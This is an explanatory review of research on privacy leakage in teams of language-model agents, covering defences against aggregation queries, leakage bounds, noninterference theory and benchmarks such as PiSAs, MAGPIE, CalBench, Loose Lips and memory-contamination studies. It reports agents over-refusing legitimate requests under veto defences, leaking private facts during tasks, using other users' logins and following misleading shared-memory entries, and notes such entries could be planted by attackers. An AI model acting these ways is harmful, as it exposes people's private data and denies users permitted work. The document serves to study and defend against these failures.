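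The average of the two figures in each cell is a useful check, because an agent that answers everything correctly (0 and 100) and one that refuses everything (100 and 0) both average 50. Step-by-step reasoning also averages 50 on Qwen and Gemini. Estimating intent raises the average to between 73 and 78, mostly because the agents refuse far more often, which lowers the figure for legitimate users by up to 13 percentage points.

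Pooling histories keeps more of the legitimate work, and Patil and colleagues consider it the best-balanced defence. Self-voting is the right comparison, since it also takes several votes but shares nothing between agents. On average, pooling scores about 1 point higher than self-voting on Qwen, 3 on Gemini and 4 on GPT-5. With only 119 scenarios, differences this small could be due to chance. On GPT-5, the list and past queries alone did about as well as pooling, so a more capable model may need less elaborate help.

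None of these defences is reliable yet. The researchers paired each sensitive scenario with a legitimate one and counted a success only when both had the right outcome. The best result was 61.8%, for pooled histories on Gemini.

### Sharing information in order to protect it

The pooled vote can itself reveal the secret to an agent. To judge whether the next answer is safe, each agent sees what the questioner asked the other agents and what they replied. If Alice has already obtained the names and the purchases, the insurance agent has both in its context, along with its own table, so it can draw the conclusion about John that the defence is meant to prevent. An audit of internal messages, such as AgentLeak's, could well count the shared histories as leaks.

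The trade may be worth it if the agents are more trustworthy than the questioner. It is harder to justify if the agents belong to different companies, as a shop and an insurer usually would. A small program could do part of the same job while exposing less data. It would record which tables each questioner has used and refuse the last one in a dangerous set, without needing access to the answers. But it would also refuse every legitimate request that needs the same three tables, and a model's judgement might help in those cases.

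A veto also becomes stricter as a team grows. If each agent wrongly votes to block 10% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, three agents together refuse 27% of them and ten agents refuse 65%.

All the stronger defences rely on someone having written down the dangerous combinations. In the experiment, the agents' instructions name the combination and say that having part of it is fine. A real organisation would have to find the dangerous combinations itself, which is hard because there are many combinations to check and most are harmless. The median AgentLeak case has 29 private fields, which form 406 pairs and 3,654 sets of three.

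Past queries also don't show what a questioner already knows. If Alice has a customer list from an old job, she needs only two of the three tables. She can spread her questions over several accounts, too, so that no single account's history contains them all.

### Leakage limits in a chain of agents

An organisation might limit how much each agent can reveal instead of listing the combinations of answers that reveal a secret. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) examines this idea for a sequence of agents, each passing its output to the next.

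They measure leakage by mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount that knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Agent i receives the previous output O_(i−1) and some ordinary task data. It also has its own secret S_i, and it produces the output O_i. The local limit is

I(O_i; S_i) ≤ ε_i

so no agent's output may reveal more than ε_i about that agent's own secret. Asif and Amiri prove that the final output of N agents then satisfies

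I(O_N; S_1, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1) ε_1 + 2^(N−2) ε_2 + … + ε_N

The proof assumes that the secrets are independent and that earlier secrets affect later outputs only through the messages passed down the chain. If every agent has the same limit ε, the right-hand side becomes (2^N − 1)ε. For five agents limited to 0.1 bits each, this is 3.1 bits, and the first agent accounts for 1.6 of them. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage grows exponentially along the chain and that early agents need the strictest controls.

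The formula is only an upper bound, however, and a shorter argument from the same assumptions gives a much lower one. Let T_i be what agent i's output reveals about all the secrets so far. It splits into two parts:

T_i = I(O_i; S_i) + I(O_i; S_1, …, S_(i−1) | S_i)

The first part is at most ε_i. The second is what the output reveals about earlier secrets, given the agent's own secret. That information all came through the previous message, so the second part can't exceed T_(i−1). Therefore T_i ≤ ε_i + T_(i−1), and the total for the chain is at most ε_1 + … + ε_N. The published proof gets powers of two because it counts the earlier leakage twice at each step.

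| Agents, each limited to 0.1 bits | Published bound | Sum of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 102.3 | 1.0 |

Local limits therefore control the total when the assumptions hold, but may not control it at all otherwise. Suppose the records agent has a one-bit secret, whether a patient has epilepsy, and both answers are equally likely. It flips a coin and saves the result in a shared file. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends the opposite. The message alone reveals nothing, so the agent meets a limit of zero. The next agent reads the file, reverses the answer if the coin landed tails, and outputs the diagnosis. This reveals nothing about the second agent's own secret, so it also meets a limit of zero, even though the chain has disclosed the full bit.

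The shared file breaks the second assumption because the next agent can use the file to decode the message. Similarly, the customer number in John's case means nothing by itself but makes it possible to combine the answers.

The theorem also covers only an observer who sees the final output. Alice sees every answer, and the secret she wants is not in any one agent's table. So a limit on what each agent reveals about its own table doesn't determine how much she can learn.

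In Asif and Amiri's experiments, agents leaked more about their own secrets in longer chains. With LLaMA-7B on medical exam questions, average estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Although this increase seems to support exponential growth, it is not evidence that a fixed local leak grows as it passes from agent to agent, because the figures average I(O_i; S_i), the local leakage that the theorem assumes to be limited.

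They trained the agents with a penalty on this local leakage. In the five-agent chain, average leakage fell from 1.05 to 0.14, while success on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 81%. An attacker who tried to guess the secrets failed 70% of the time, up from 21%. The penalty applies to each agent separately, so its success supports the simple sum more than the claim that local limits are not enough. The leakage figures come from a neural network trained to find connections between output and secret, so a low figure may partly reflect connections it missed.

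### Secure components that leak when connected

Computer scientists faced a related problem decades ago, when military systems had to keep secret and unclassified users apart on the same machine. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed a strict rule called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

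To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence with the commands of group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with user u if

output to u after w = output to u after P_G(w)

for every possible w. In the clinic, this would mean deleting everything the doctors ever typed and finding the receptionist's screen unchanged. The clinic's agents could not do their job under this rule, since the forty-minute slot on the receptionist's screen depends on what the doctor wrote. A team that passes on useful conclusions from private data needs exceptions, and someone has to decide what they are.

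Goguen and Meseguer also say that they do not address the "aggregation problem", in which someone infers unauthorised information from authorised information. John's case is an example. The three agents need not be connected, because Alice combines their answers herself.

Connecting components can create new leaks. Daryl McCullough studied this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). The original rule suits only deterministic systems, in which the inputs determine the outputs. For other systems, researchers used a looser rule called deducibility security, which requires that a public user can never rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs from what they see.

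*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, shows how two machines can each satisfy this rule but break it together. Machine A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has handled. This reveals nothing about its secret inputs, because someone who hears "odd" can't tell whether A received a secret message or sent one of its own, which it can do at any time before stopping.

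Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it. When the two are connected, every secret message one sends goes to the other, and A's "stop" signal goes to B. If they exchange three messages, both count three and announce "odd". If someone outside sends A one more secret message, A counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". Anyone who hears the two announcements differ knows that a secret message came in from outside.

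The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that it is not difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. No test of A or B alone would reveal the leak, because neither machine has the fault on its own.

### Properties that survive connection

McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that affects later public behaviour, even if a public input follows immediately. Machine B fails because a secret message just before "stop" changes its count, and B has no time to send a message of its own to hide the change. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), McCullough reports that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected.

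Other properties survive only some kinds of connection. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares one-way chains, where each system passes its output to the next, with feedback, where the second system also replies to the first. The table combines McLean's results with two from *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002), which lists restrictiveness and a related property, forward correctability, among those that survive any connection.

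| Property | What it requires, roughly | One-way chain | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret activity can occur alongside any public activity | Survives | Survives |
| Restrictiveness | Secret inputs never affect later public behaviour | Survives | Survives |
| Forward correctability | The system can hide an added or removed secret input by adjusting only what comes later | Survives | Survives |
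| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity leaves another possible run | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret inputs can occur alongside any public activity, though secret outputs may differ | Survives | Not in general |
| Deducibility security | No public view rules out any secret inputs | Not established here | Not in general |

Every component in the table has the same property. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) likewise proves McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when components are connected without feedback, and gives a method for preserving it when there is feedback.

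The properties that still hold under feedback have drawbacks. McLean points out that separability prevents public events from affecting secret ones, and that noninference is too weak in general because adding a secret input may still change what the public sees. Feedback is also hard to avoid in an agent team. When the clinic's coordinator asks the records agent a question, the reply creates feedback, so the results for one-way chains don't apply. Removing connections can help. Mantel notes that a system automatically satisfies most of these properties if its secret and public components are not connected.

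### Why the old proofs don't transfer to language models

These properties cover which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. This matters for language models because their output is partly random. Suppose the scheduling agent offers a forty-minute slot to 99% of patients with epilepsy and 1% of the others. Both kinds of patient can get either length, so a rule about possibilities may not be violated. But if half the patients have epilepsy, someone who sees a forty-minute slot can be 99% sure of the diagnosis. Mutual information takes probabilities into account, so it would detect this leak and put it at about 0.92 bits.

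Nobody can yet prove restrictiveness for a language model's free text, but engineers can make guarantees about the ordinary software around it, including software that attaches labels to data. For example, if a fixed form lets the records agent choose only from four appointment lengths and eight specialties, the agent has 32 possible messages, and each can carry at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Three such messages can carry at most 15 bits, even if the secrets are related and one person reads them all, as long as their timing reveals nothing. Five bits are more than enough to reveal whether a patient has epilepsy, so someone has to check what a reader who has already seen the others could learn from each of the 32 messages.

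## PiSAs and the agent system shared by many users

AgentLeak marks which facts a task needs, but not which agents are entitled to see them. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) labels both for every fact in its scenarios. PiSAs, short for Privacy in Shared Agentic Systems, models a workplace where several people use one connected system of agents. Nobody is trying to steal information, so every leak is accidental. Each person has given the system some private information, and the agents have to combine parts of it to reach a decision, such as when to hold a meeting.

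### Task need and permission to know

Suppose Maya is arranging a meeting, and her colleague Avi has an oncology appointment from 10 to 11. Maya needs to know that Avi is unavailable then, but not why. Avi's notes may well put both in one sentence. Gupta and colleagues track them as two facts, so they can credit an agent for telling Maya that Avi is unavailable and penalize it for telling her the reason.

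Each fact has an appropriateness label, which shows whether the task needs it. It also has a visibility label for each user, which shows whether that person may know it. The task may need a fact that a user may not know, or the reverse. In this version of the example, Maya is also Avi's manager and approved the medical leave, while Emery works in another department and has no part in the meeting.

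| | The recipient may know it | The recipient may not know it |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs it | Maya's agent learns that Avi is busy from 10 to 11 | An agent saves Avi's busy hour in notes that Emery's agent can read |
| The task does not need it | An agent repeats the oncology appointment to Maya in a scheduling message | An agent tells Emery about the oncology appointment |

Ordinary access control would allow everything in the left column, including the needless repetition of a diagnosis. A list of facts the task needs, like AgentLeak's allowed set, would allow everything in the top row, including the note that Emery's agent can read. Only the top left cell is acceptable by both criteria.

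### 265 decisions that need no private details

The October 2026 version of PiSAs has 265 scenarios in nine task families. Three families come from IT work: scheduling meetings, assigning software tickets and rating the severity of a security incident. The other six cover hospital discharge, thesis defences, manuscript submission, drone flights, museum loans and event permits. Gupta and colleagues based the rules on real documents where they could, such as US drone regulations and the Smithsonian's loan policy.

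Every scenario has one correct decision. A program works out the smallest set of facts needed to reach it and discards any scenario where two different sets would be enough, so there is a definite list of what the agents should gather. The agents can always reach the decision without sharing a private detail. For example, "unavailable from 10 to 11" works just as well as the medical reason for being unavailable.

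There are three kinds of unneeded facts. Some are private details attached to a useful fact, like Avi's appointment. Others are distractors, which seem relevant but should not affect the decision. In one security incident, for example, an executive knows that a critical rating could trigger disclosure obligations and upset investors. The rest are ordinary personal matters, such as a family dispute over an inheritance.

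The researchers ran the scenarios in three arrangements. In the first, one agent serves all the users and holds all their information. In the second, each user has an agent that holds only that user's information, and a coordinator, which represents none of the users, questions these agents. In the third, there is no coordinator, and the decision-maker's agent writes to the other agents as peers.

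PiSAs tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and told all of them to put privacy first and share the absolute minimum. To save money, the main results use 90 of the 265 scenarios, ten from each family, with three runs of each. An unneeded fact counts as shared if it gets out in any of the three runs.

In one scheduling example, Eli has a legal consultation on Monday and an oncology infusion on Tuesday, and a hearing condition makes one of the two possible meeting rooms unsuitable. All three arrangements correctly chose Wednesday and the other room. The single agent named the consultation, the infusion and the diagnosis in its working summary. When a coordinator asked, Eli's agent mentioned a "medical appointment" and past medical episodes in the room. When a peer asked, it referred only to "prior commitments", but still said that Eli had a documented medical condition.

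The single agent's final schedule left out all of Eli's medical details, but PiSAs scores the working summary and the messages between agents, not the final schedule. Its results therefore describe how a system handles information before it answers. AgentLeak instead compared the final answers of single agents and teams, and found that the teams' answers leaked less private information.

### Dividing the data reduced violations

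The table shows averages over the eight models. Completeness is the share of needed facts that the agents gathered, and utility is the share of runs that ended in the correct decision.

| Arrangement | Unneeded facts shared, any of three runs | Unneeded facts shared, average run | Facts exposed to a wrong user, any of three runs | Completeness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all data | 36.8% | 29.3% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
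| Coordinator | 26.4% | 17.7% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Peers | 19.0% | 12.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Dividing the data among agents reduced the sharing of unneeded facts for all eight models in the peer arrangement and for seven of the eight with a coordinator. The exception was Kimi-K2.5, whose rate rose from 49.5% to 57.9%. This is some of the best evidence that a team can be safer than one agent with every permission.

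Gupta and colleagues explain that a single agent surfaces what it knows, while agents in a team have to ask each other for information. Teams therefore shared less of everything, including what the task needed. If they had cut needed and unneeded facts in the same proportion, teams with a coordinator would have shared an average of 21.4% of unneeded facts per run, and teams of peers 17.4%. The actual rates were 17.7% and 12.0%. By this rough calculation, sharing less in general accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in both arrangements, and better selection accounts for the rest.

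The better models selected more in this way. With a coordinator, Claude Fable 5.1 cut unneeded facts from 40.3% to 18.1% and still gathered 82.9% of the needed ones, down from 98.7% as a single agent. It made the correct decision in 71.2% of runs, down from 83.3%.

A second experiment casts doubt on the single-agent baseline. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 36 scenarios to compare privacy instructions. Under the same strict instruction as before, the single agent shared 6.5% of unneeded facts, the coordinator team 17.6% and the peers 10.3%. In the main experiment, the same model's figures were 24.8%, 16.1% and 9.2%. The team figures barely changed, so the smaller sample probably doesn't explain why the single agent did so much better, though a difference in settings might. Until someone finds the cause, the evidence for dividing data rests on the main experiment's eight models, and the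 second experiment reversed the result for one of them.

The 100% in the visibility column also follows from how PiSAs defines exposure. When one agent serves everyone, its context always contains something that at least one user is not allowed to know, and PiSAs counts this as exposure even if the agent never tells that user. The figure is a reasonable warning about the design, but it does not measure what the agent did.

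Among the teams, one task family, ticket assignment, has a large effect on the visibility average. In these tasks, agents exposed at least 54% of the restricted facts to a wrong user, whatever the model and arrangement. For Fable 5.1 among peers, ticket assignment accounts for about 6 of the 10.2 percentage points in the nine-family average, and seven of the other eight families are below 5%. Such high rates across all models suggest that the starting material or the labels are partly responsible. They also raise some doubt about whether agents could finish these tasks without committing what PiSAs scores as a violation.

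### Why privacy and utility belong in the same table

PrivacyAlign-Nemotron-4B is a small model trained to respect contextual integrity. With a coordinator and the strict instruction, it shared only 1.3% of unneeded facts, the lowest rate in the study, but it also gathered only 2.4% of the needed ones. A test that measured privacy alone would have ranked this system first, even though it hardly worked.

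This team still made the correct decision in 21.3% of runs. Most of the task families have between four and seven possible outcomes, so an agent that knows almost nothing will sometimes be right by luck. Completeness is therefore a useful check on utility. Utility is also a useful check on completeness, because with a coordinator GPT-6 Astra gathered 78.4% of the needed facts but decided correctly in only 33.7% of runs.

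Gupta and colleagues combine these measures into a strict failure rate. A run fails if the agents share even one unneeded fact, expose one fact to the wrong user or miss one needed fact. By this standard, the teams failed in 79.6% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The rate does not account for severity, so a missing room number counts the same as a leaked diagnosis.

Reporting both unneeded sharing and completeness also helps in judging a defence. The researchers tried two filters that clean an agent's output, Privasis and PrivacyChecker, on a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent. They report that unneeded sharing fell from 24.8% to about 6%, while completeness fell from 97.0% to 74.6% and 77.9%. But in the experiment with 36 scenarios, the agent without a filter had 6.5% unneeded sharing and 81.4% completeness. Compared with that baseline, the filters lowered completeness by several points and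 made almost no improvement in privacy.

Privacy and utility can improve together. In a smaller test on ticket assignment, again with one GPT-5.6 Sol agent, the researchers changed how they presented facts that came with a private detail. Noting that the detail was sensitive reduced unneeded sharing only from 18.0% to 16.5%. Supplying the fact without the private detail, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", reduced it to 4.9%. Correct decisions also rose from 26.7% to 42.7%, though with wide margins of error.

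The agents had trouble separating the useful part of a fact from the private part. Averaged over all models and arrangements, they shared 53.0% of the distractors and 35.9% of the attached details, but only 1.6% of the unrelated personal facts. A warning to keep personal matters out of messages would therefore target the one kind of fact that agents already handle well. A clean version helps much more but, like AgentLeak's filter, it requires somebody to decide first what the task needs.

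### Shared memory moves the leak

The researchers also compared four memory setups. Without memory, each agent keeps the full text of everything it has read. With private memory, it replaces that text with notes that only it can read. Shared memory adds a common store to the full text, and hybrid memory combines the common store with private notes. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with violations counted over three runs. This comparison covers completeness but not utility.

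| Arrangement and memory | Unneeded facts shared | Facts exposed to a wrong user | Completeness | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, none | 16.1% | 11.0% | 58.9% | 12.7 |
| Coordinator, private | 13.7% | 10.1% | 54.3% | 12.3 |
| Coordinator, shared | 12.4% | 34.8% | 66.4% | 5.7 |
| Coordinator, hybrid | 11.8% | 36.5% | 65.5% | 6.1 |
| Peers, none | 9.2% | 13.4% | 53.9% | 12.9 |
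| Peers, private | 9.4% | 13.4% | 47.1% | 12.0 |
| Peers, shared | 9.1% | 34.4% | 68.2% | 3.1 |
| Peers, hybrid | 7.7% | 33.9% | 66.9% | 3.1 |

Shared memory made the teams' work more complete and cut the number of messages by more than half. It also roughly tripled the exposure of information to the wrong users, even though the agents were told to write only what every team member was authorised to see. A tester who read only the messages would have concluded that shared memory improved privacy.

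The first column has a similar gap because it covers the working summary and the messages but not the memory. An unneeded fact that moves from a message to a shared note is therefore no longer counted, though the visibility labels reveal the move. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the lower rates reflect such moves rather than a true reduction.

The count for shared memory is strict in another way, because it treats a note as a violation if even one user isn't allowed to know its contents, whether or not that user's agent ever uses it. If seven of eight colleagues are allowed to know that Avi is busy and the eighth isn't, saving that fact in the shared store is a violation. That seems fair for a store that every agent reads automatically, as in this experiment, but it would overstate the harm in a system that checks permissions each time an agent looks something up.

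Private memory kept exposure close to its level without memory but reduced completeness somewhat, probably because the agents dropped useful facts when they condensed their notes. All memory in PiSAs lasts for a single run, so the experiment can't show whether a note from one task leaks in the next or gives a later user a wrong answer.

### MAGPIE, where agents must reveal something

Every PiSAs task has a solution that reveals no private details, but many real negotiations do not. A buyer who never hints at a budget, for example, may never get a deal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations built around this problem, up from 158 tasks in an earlier version (*MAGPIE*, 2025). Each negotiation involves three to seven agents with conflicting interests, who have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. The designers made sure that a solution exists if the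 agents know each other's private information, but not that the agents can find one without it.

In one example, several parties negotiate a renewable energy project. Eleanor runs a power company whose overloaded grid hub needs a $200 million repair that will take 36 months, and she wants to keep this private. Ben, a commissioner, wants a quick agreement because a secret data centre is about to raise demand. Ben's agent told Eleanor's that a new mega project was coming, which gave away his secret. Eleanor's agent said a 36-month plan with 70% public funding was the only way. The researchers count this statement as a partial leak because it hints at the repair.

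GPT-5 agents leaked 25.0% of the facts they were explicitly told to protect, mostly through hints, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents leaked 50.7%. Without that instruction, they leaked 35.1% and 56.0%, respectively. The paper's abstract presents 35.1% as GPT-5's result with the explicit instruction, but the results table does not support this.

The agents rarely reached a deal. GPT-4 did best, with full agreement in 13.5% of negotiations without the privacy instruction and 9.2% with it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached full agreement. Juneja and colleagues also scored the latest proposal by how many of the requirements it met. Scores were generally higher for models that leaked more, but GPT-5 had the lowest leak rates and generally the highest scores, so leaking more was not the only way to score higher.

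A MAGPIE leak also means something different from a PiSAs violation. Gupta and colleagues point out that every private item in MAGPIE matters to the task, so every item would pass their own test of whether the task needs a fact. Eleanor's demand for 36 months could be a failure to protect her secret or just her opening position, and the 25.0% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

### CalBench and the cost of saying too little

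*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary problem, scheduling meetings. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 time slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, each with three participants, and the agents have to find a common slot through conversation. Often someone must move an existing appointment, and in half of the 90 tasks some appointments carry a much higher penalty for being moved than others. For comparison, a solver with access to every calendar calculates the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

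The seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings, and no agent revealed what a private appointment was about. CalBench's setup makes privacy easier to protect than in PiSAs. Its agents are explicitly told not to share appointment details with people outside a meeting. Their calendars also list the slot and the cost of moving each appointment separately from its description, so the agents start with a version of each fact that leaves out the private details, which helped most in PiSAs.

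The agents could still learn about each other's calendars from the conversation. CalBench measures this by what each agent comes to believe. At the start, an agent gives every slot in a colleague's calendar a 0.5 probability of being busy. If b_k is its later belief about slot k, the privacy loss is

Σ_k |b_k − 0.5|

so learning one slot for certain adds 0.5. The researchers ask the agents to report their own beliefs and count only changes towards the truth, which makes the result a lower bound.

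In the tasks with unequal costs, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little by this measure, but it had by far the highest unnecessary cost and the least fair division of the burden. Its agents mentioned their own costs or constraints in 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so their colleagues knew less about whose appointments were costly to move. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the fairest results, so privacy alone did not cause the unfairness, and it matters which facts an agent withholds.

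GPT-5.4 Mini may also have stayed silent because it interpreted its instructions cautiously. They forbid agents to share their cost functions and tell them to describe difficulty only in general terms.

The trade-off was large in tests of simple programs without a language model. When costs were unequal, a program that sent the organiser the cost of every slot scheduled all the meetings, while one that revealed nothing by the researchers' measure scheduled 48.9% of them.

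### Longer conversations in Loose Lips

*Loose Lips* tests how two agents behave in a continuing conversation. Its 4,410 dialogues pair ten invented people with one another across 49 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a psychiatrist. Each person has an average of 147 recorded facts, and the sender's agent has to choose which to mention. Seven open-weight models played the sender.

The main result is that leakage rose up to threefold when conversations lengthened from one turn to six. The largest increase was in Qwen3-4B-Thinking without a privacy instruction, which leaked about 1.6% of the forbidden facts over one turn and 4.9% over six. (A table in the appendix prints these figures ten times too high.) With a privacy instruction, the same model's leakage rose only about 1.5-fold. Qwen3-8B-Thinking leaked about the same amount at both lengths, so longer conversations are a much greater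 risk for some models than for others.

The percentages are small partly because each person has so many facts. If 100 of them are off limits for a task, a rate of 4.9% means the agent reveals about five. PiSAs scenarios typically have fewer than 20 unneeded facts, so the two benchmarks' rates are not comparable.

The researchers also found that models which shared more of what a task needed leaked more, and they conclude that capability and leakage are structurally coupled. But when they told agents to consider whether each disclosure suited its recipient, leakage fell by about 61% on average, with no loss of completeness. The clean versions in PiSAs also helped with both. A trade-off between models therefore doesn't prove that any one model must share less of what a task needs in order to leak less.

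### Who decides what a correct flow is

All these rates depend on a judgment about what the agents should have shared. PiSAs and *Loose Lips* both have a language model make that judgment as three personas, whose attitudes to privacy are strict, pragmatic and unconcerned. PiSAs takes a majority vote for most of its visibility labels, while *Loose Lips* weights the three answers. If only the strict persona objects to a disclosure, a majority vote permits it, but a weighted score still counts it as a partial violation.

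Gupta and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement more thoroughly than most benchmarks do. Three IT specialists reviewed each of 600 facts from the three IT task families. A majority of them agreed with 86.5% of the task-need labels and 80.6% of the visibility labels. Cohen's kappa for visibility was only 0.37, partly because PiSAs labels many cases by a fixed rule that the owner of a fact and the person making the decision can always see what they need. Where the label required judgement, agreement was 83.5% and kappa was 0.64.

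The specialists agreed with one another more often, in 95.8% of cases for task need and 93.5% for visibility. So the norms in these offices were fairly clear to people who know such work, and the labels sometimes differed from those norms. For task need, there were 80 cases where the specialists would have allowed a fact that PiSAs rules out, and only one where they would have ruled out a fact that PiSAs allows.

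The published agreement figures imply that PiSAs had ruled out between 280 and 400 of the sampled facts, and that the specialists would have allowed between a fifth and just over a quarter of those it ruled out. Most of these disagreements concerned useful facts with private details attached, or weak and speculative evidence. Agents often share facts like these, so some of the recorded violations may be messages that a sensible colleague would have sent.

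The visibility labels can be too lenient. In 16.4% of the cases covered by the fixed rule, the specialists would have hidden a fact that PiSAs automatically allows to be shown. For example, an employee might reasonably want a scheduling assistant to use a constraint without showing it to the manager who approves the schedule.

While revising the tasks, the researchers also found that a real decision maker could legitimately require some facts they had marked as off limits, and they changed those labels after checking the official guidance. A clinic that wants to test its own agents would need to review its labels with its doctors and billing staff. It should also be careful about choosing a model by its score. Among peers, the four Claude and GPT models in PiSAs shared between 9.2% and 11.9% of unneeded facts, and a gap that small could easily disappear if different people wrote the labels.

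## Ordinary memory entries that mislead later users

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent's memory outlasts a single run and the next user is someone else, unlike in PiSAs.

In their main example, several people ask the same agent questions. User A asks it to count last year's patients, and it correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers 2, which is right for B, and stores the exchange. User C then asks for last year's patients and, like A, means the calendar year. The agent finds B's entry, follows it and answers 2, when the right answer is 0.

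Both numbers can be correct for the same database. If the hospital admitted the two patients in January and the users ask in March, the admissions fall within the past 12 months but not within the last calendar year.

Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination. The entry lacks a scope, meaning a statement of which users or tasks it is valid for. Rules about who may see an entry might not help, since C may be entitled to read what B wrote. AgentLeak's detectors would not flag it either, because no secret escaped. Nobody attacked the agent in this case, although an attacker could plant a misleading entry on purpose.

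### Running the same task with and without the entry

Yang and colleagues describe such an agent with three operations. Let S be the shared state, which can be a store of records or simply a long conversation. After the agent serves user u, who made request x, it writes to the state:

S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

Here y is the agent's answer and a is any action it took. When a later user u′ makes request x′, the agent reads something from the state and then answers:

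z = R(S⁺, u′, x′)

(y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z)

The reading step can depend on who is asking, but many systems look only for entries with similar wording. B's and C's questions are almost identical, so B's entry closely matches C's question.

The test runs C's task twice, once from S and once from S⁺. The model, the question and all the other entries stay the same. If the answer repeatedly changes from 0 to 2, B's entry caused the change. A single wrong answer would be much weaker evidence, because even without B's entry the agent might have misread the database or taken "last year" to mean the past 12 months.

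A test that starts from empty memory includes only the first of these two runs. The agent would answer A, B and C correctly and pass on all three. Checking B's session more carefully wouldn't help, because nothing in that session is wrong.

The paired test shows that the entry caused the failure, but not which part of the entry did. In the clinical experiments, each entry also contains program code, which the agent may copy. On one database, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures. Some of these may have come from copying unsuitable code and had little to do with the first user's special request. A third run, using an entry for the same question without the special request, could separate the two explanations.

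### Three kinds of contamination

Yang and colleagues tested two systems with different kinds of shared state. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital records and stores each question with background knowledge and the code that answered it. They ran it on two clinical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which the agent sees the full history of its conversations with every user.

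The earlier entry contaminated 59.6% of later runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. These figures exclude any later task that the agent could not do correctly without the entry.

They divide the entries into three types. Semantic contamination changes what a word means. For example, one user asks for the most frequent lab tests, with microbiology cultures counted as lab tests, and the next user gets a list that also includes cultures. Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needs the number gets "nonzero" instead of 1. Procedural contamination changes the method. For example, the agent counts each patient once because an earlier user wanted that, although the later user wants every procedure counted.

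The table shows the contamination rate for each type, before and after a cleaning step discussed below.

| Setting | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to memory design. In EHRAgent, a new definition or rounding rule has one identifiable place in the record, so it transfers whenever the agent retrieves that record. A whole working method is harder to capture in one record. In Slack, the agent reads the conversation itself and readily adopts definitions and methods from it as shared rules. Formatting preferences matter less in Slack because most of the output is plain text.

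This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers designed all 34 source entries by hand, with only three to seven of each type per dataset. Two of the three semantic entries for eICU use the same phrase, "last year (past 12 months)", so the 89% largely reflects how the agent handles that phrase.

Some of the Slack entries are also worded as general rules. Under one of them, the #general channel "in our workspace" is only for official announcements, and the agent should never post anything else there. If a colleague in the same workspace then asks the agent to post a survey in the busiest channel, the agent is arguably right to follow the rule. A language model produced the Slack score by checking whether the agent had followed the earlier convention, whereas the clinical scores came from comparing answers with the correct ones.

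### How often this would happen in practice

The contamination rates apply only when the agent retrieves the misleading entry. In these tests, EHRAgent's memory held five entries, and the agent retrieved four of them for each question. A random choice would have included the misleading entry 80% of the time, and the researchers made the questions similar so that the agent would be expected to retrieve it. In a store with thousands of entries, the agent might retrieve the misleading one for 5% of questions. A 60% contamination rate would then affect 3% of answers.

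*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent retrieved other people's logins separately from how often it used them. The study used a shared memory built from the past logins of 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the agent's top five retrieved notes included another person's login. Yet an agent running on a DeepSeek model used another person's account in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another.

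The risk rose sharply when the memory lacked the user's own login and listed someone else's as the user's. Seven agents then used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. C is in a similar position because the memory contains B's definition of "last year" and no other.

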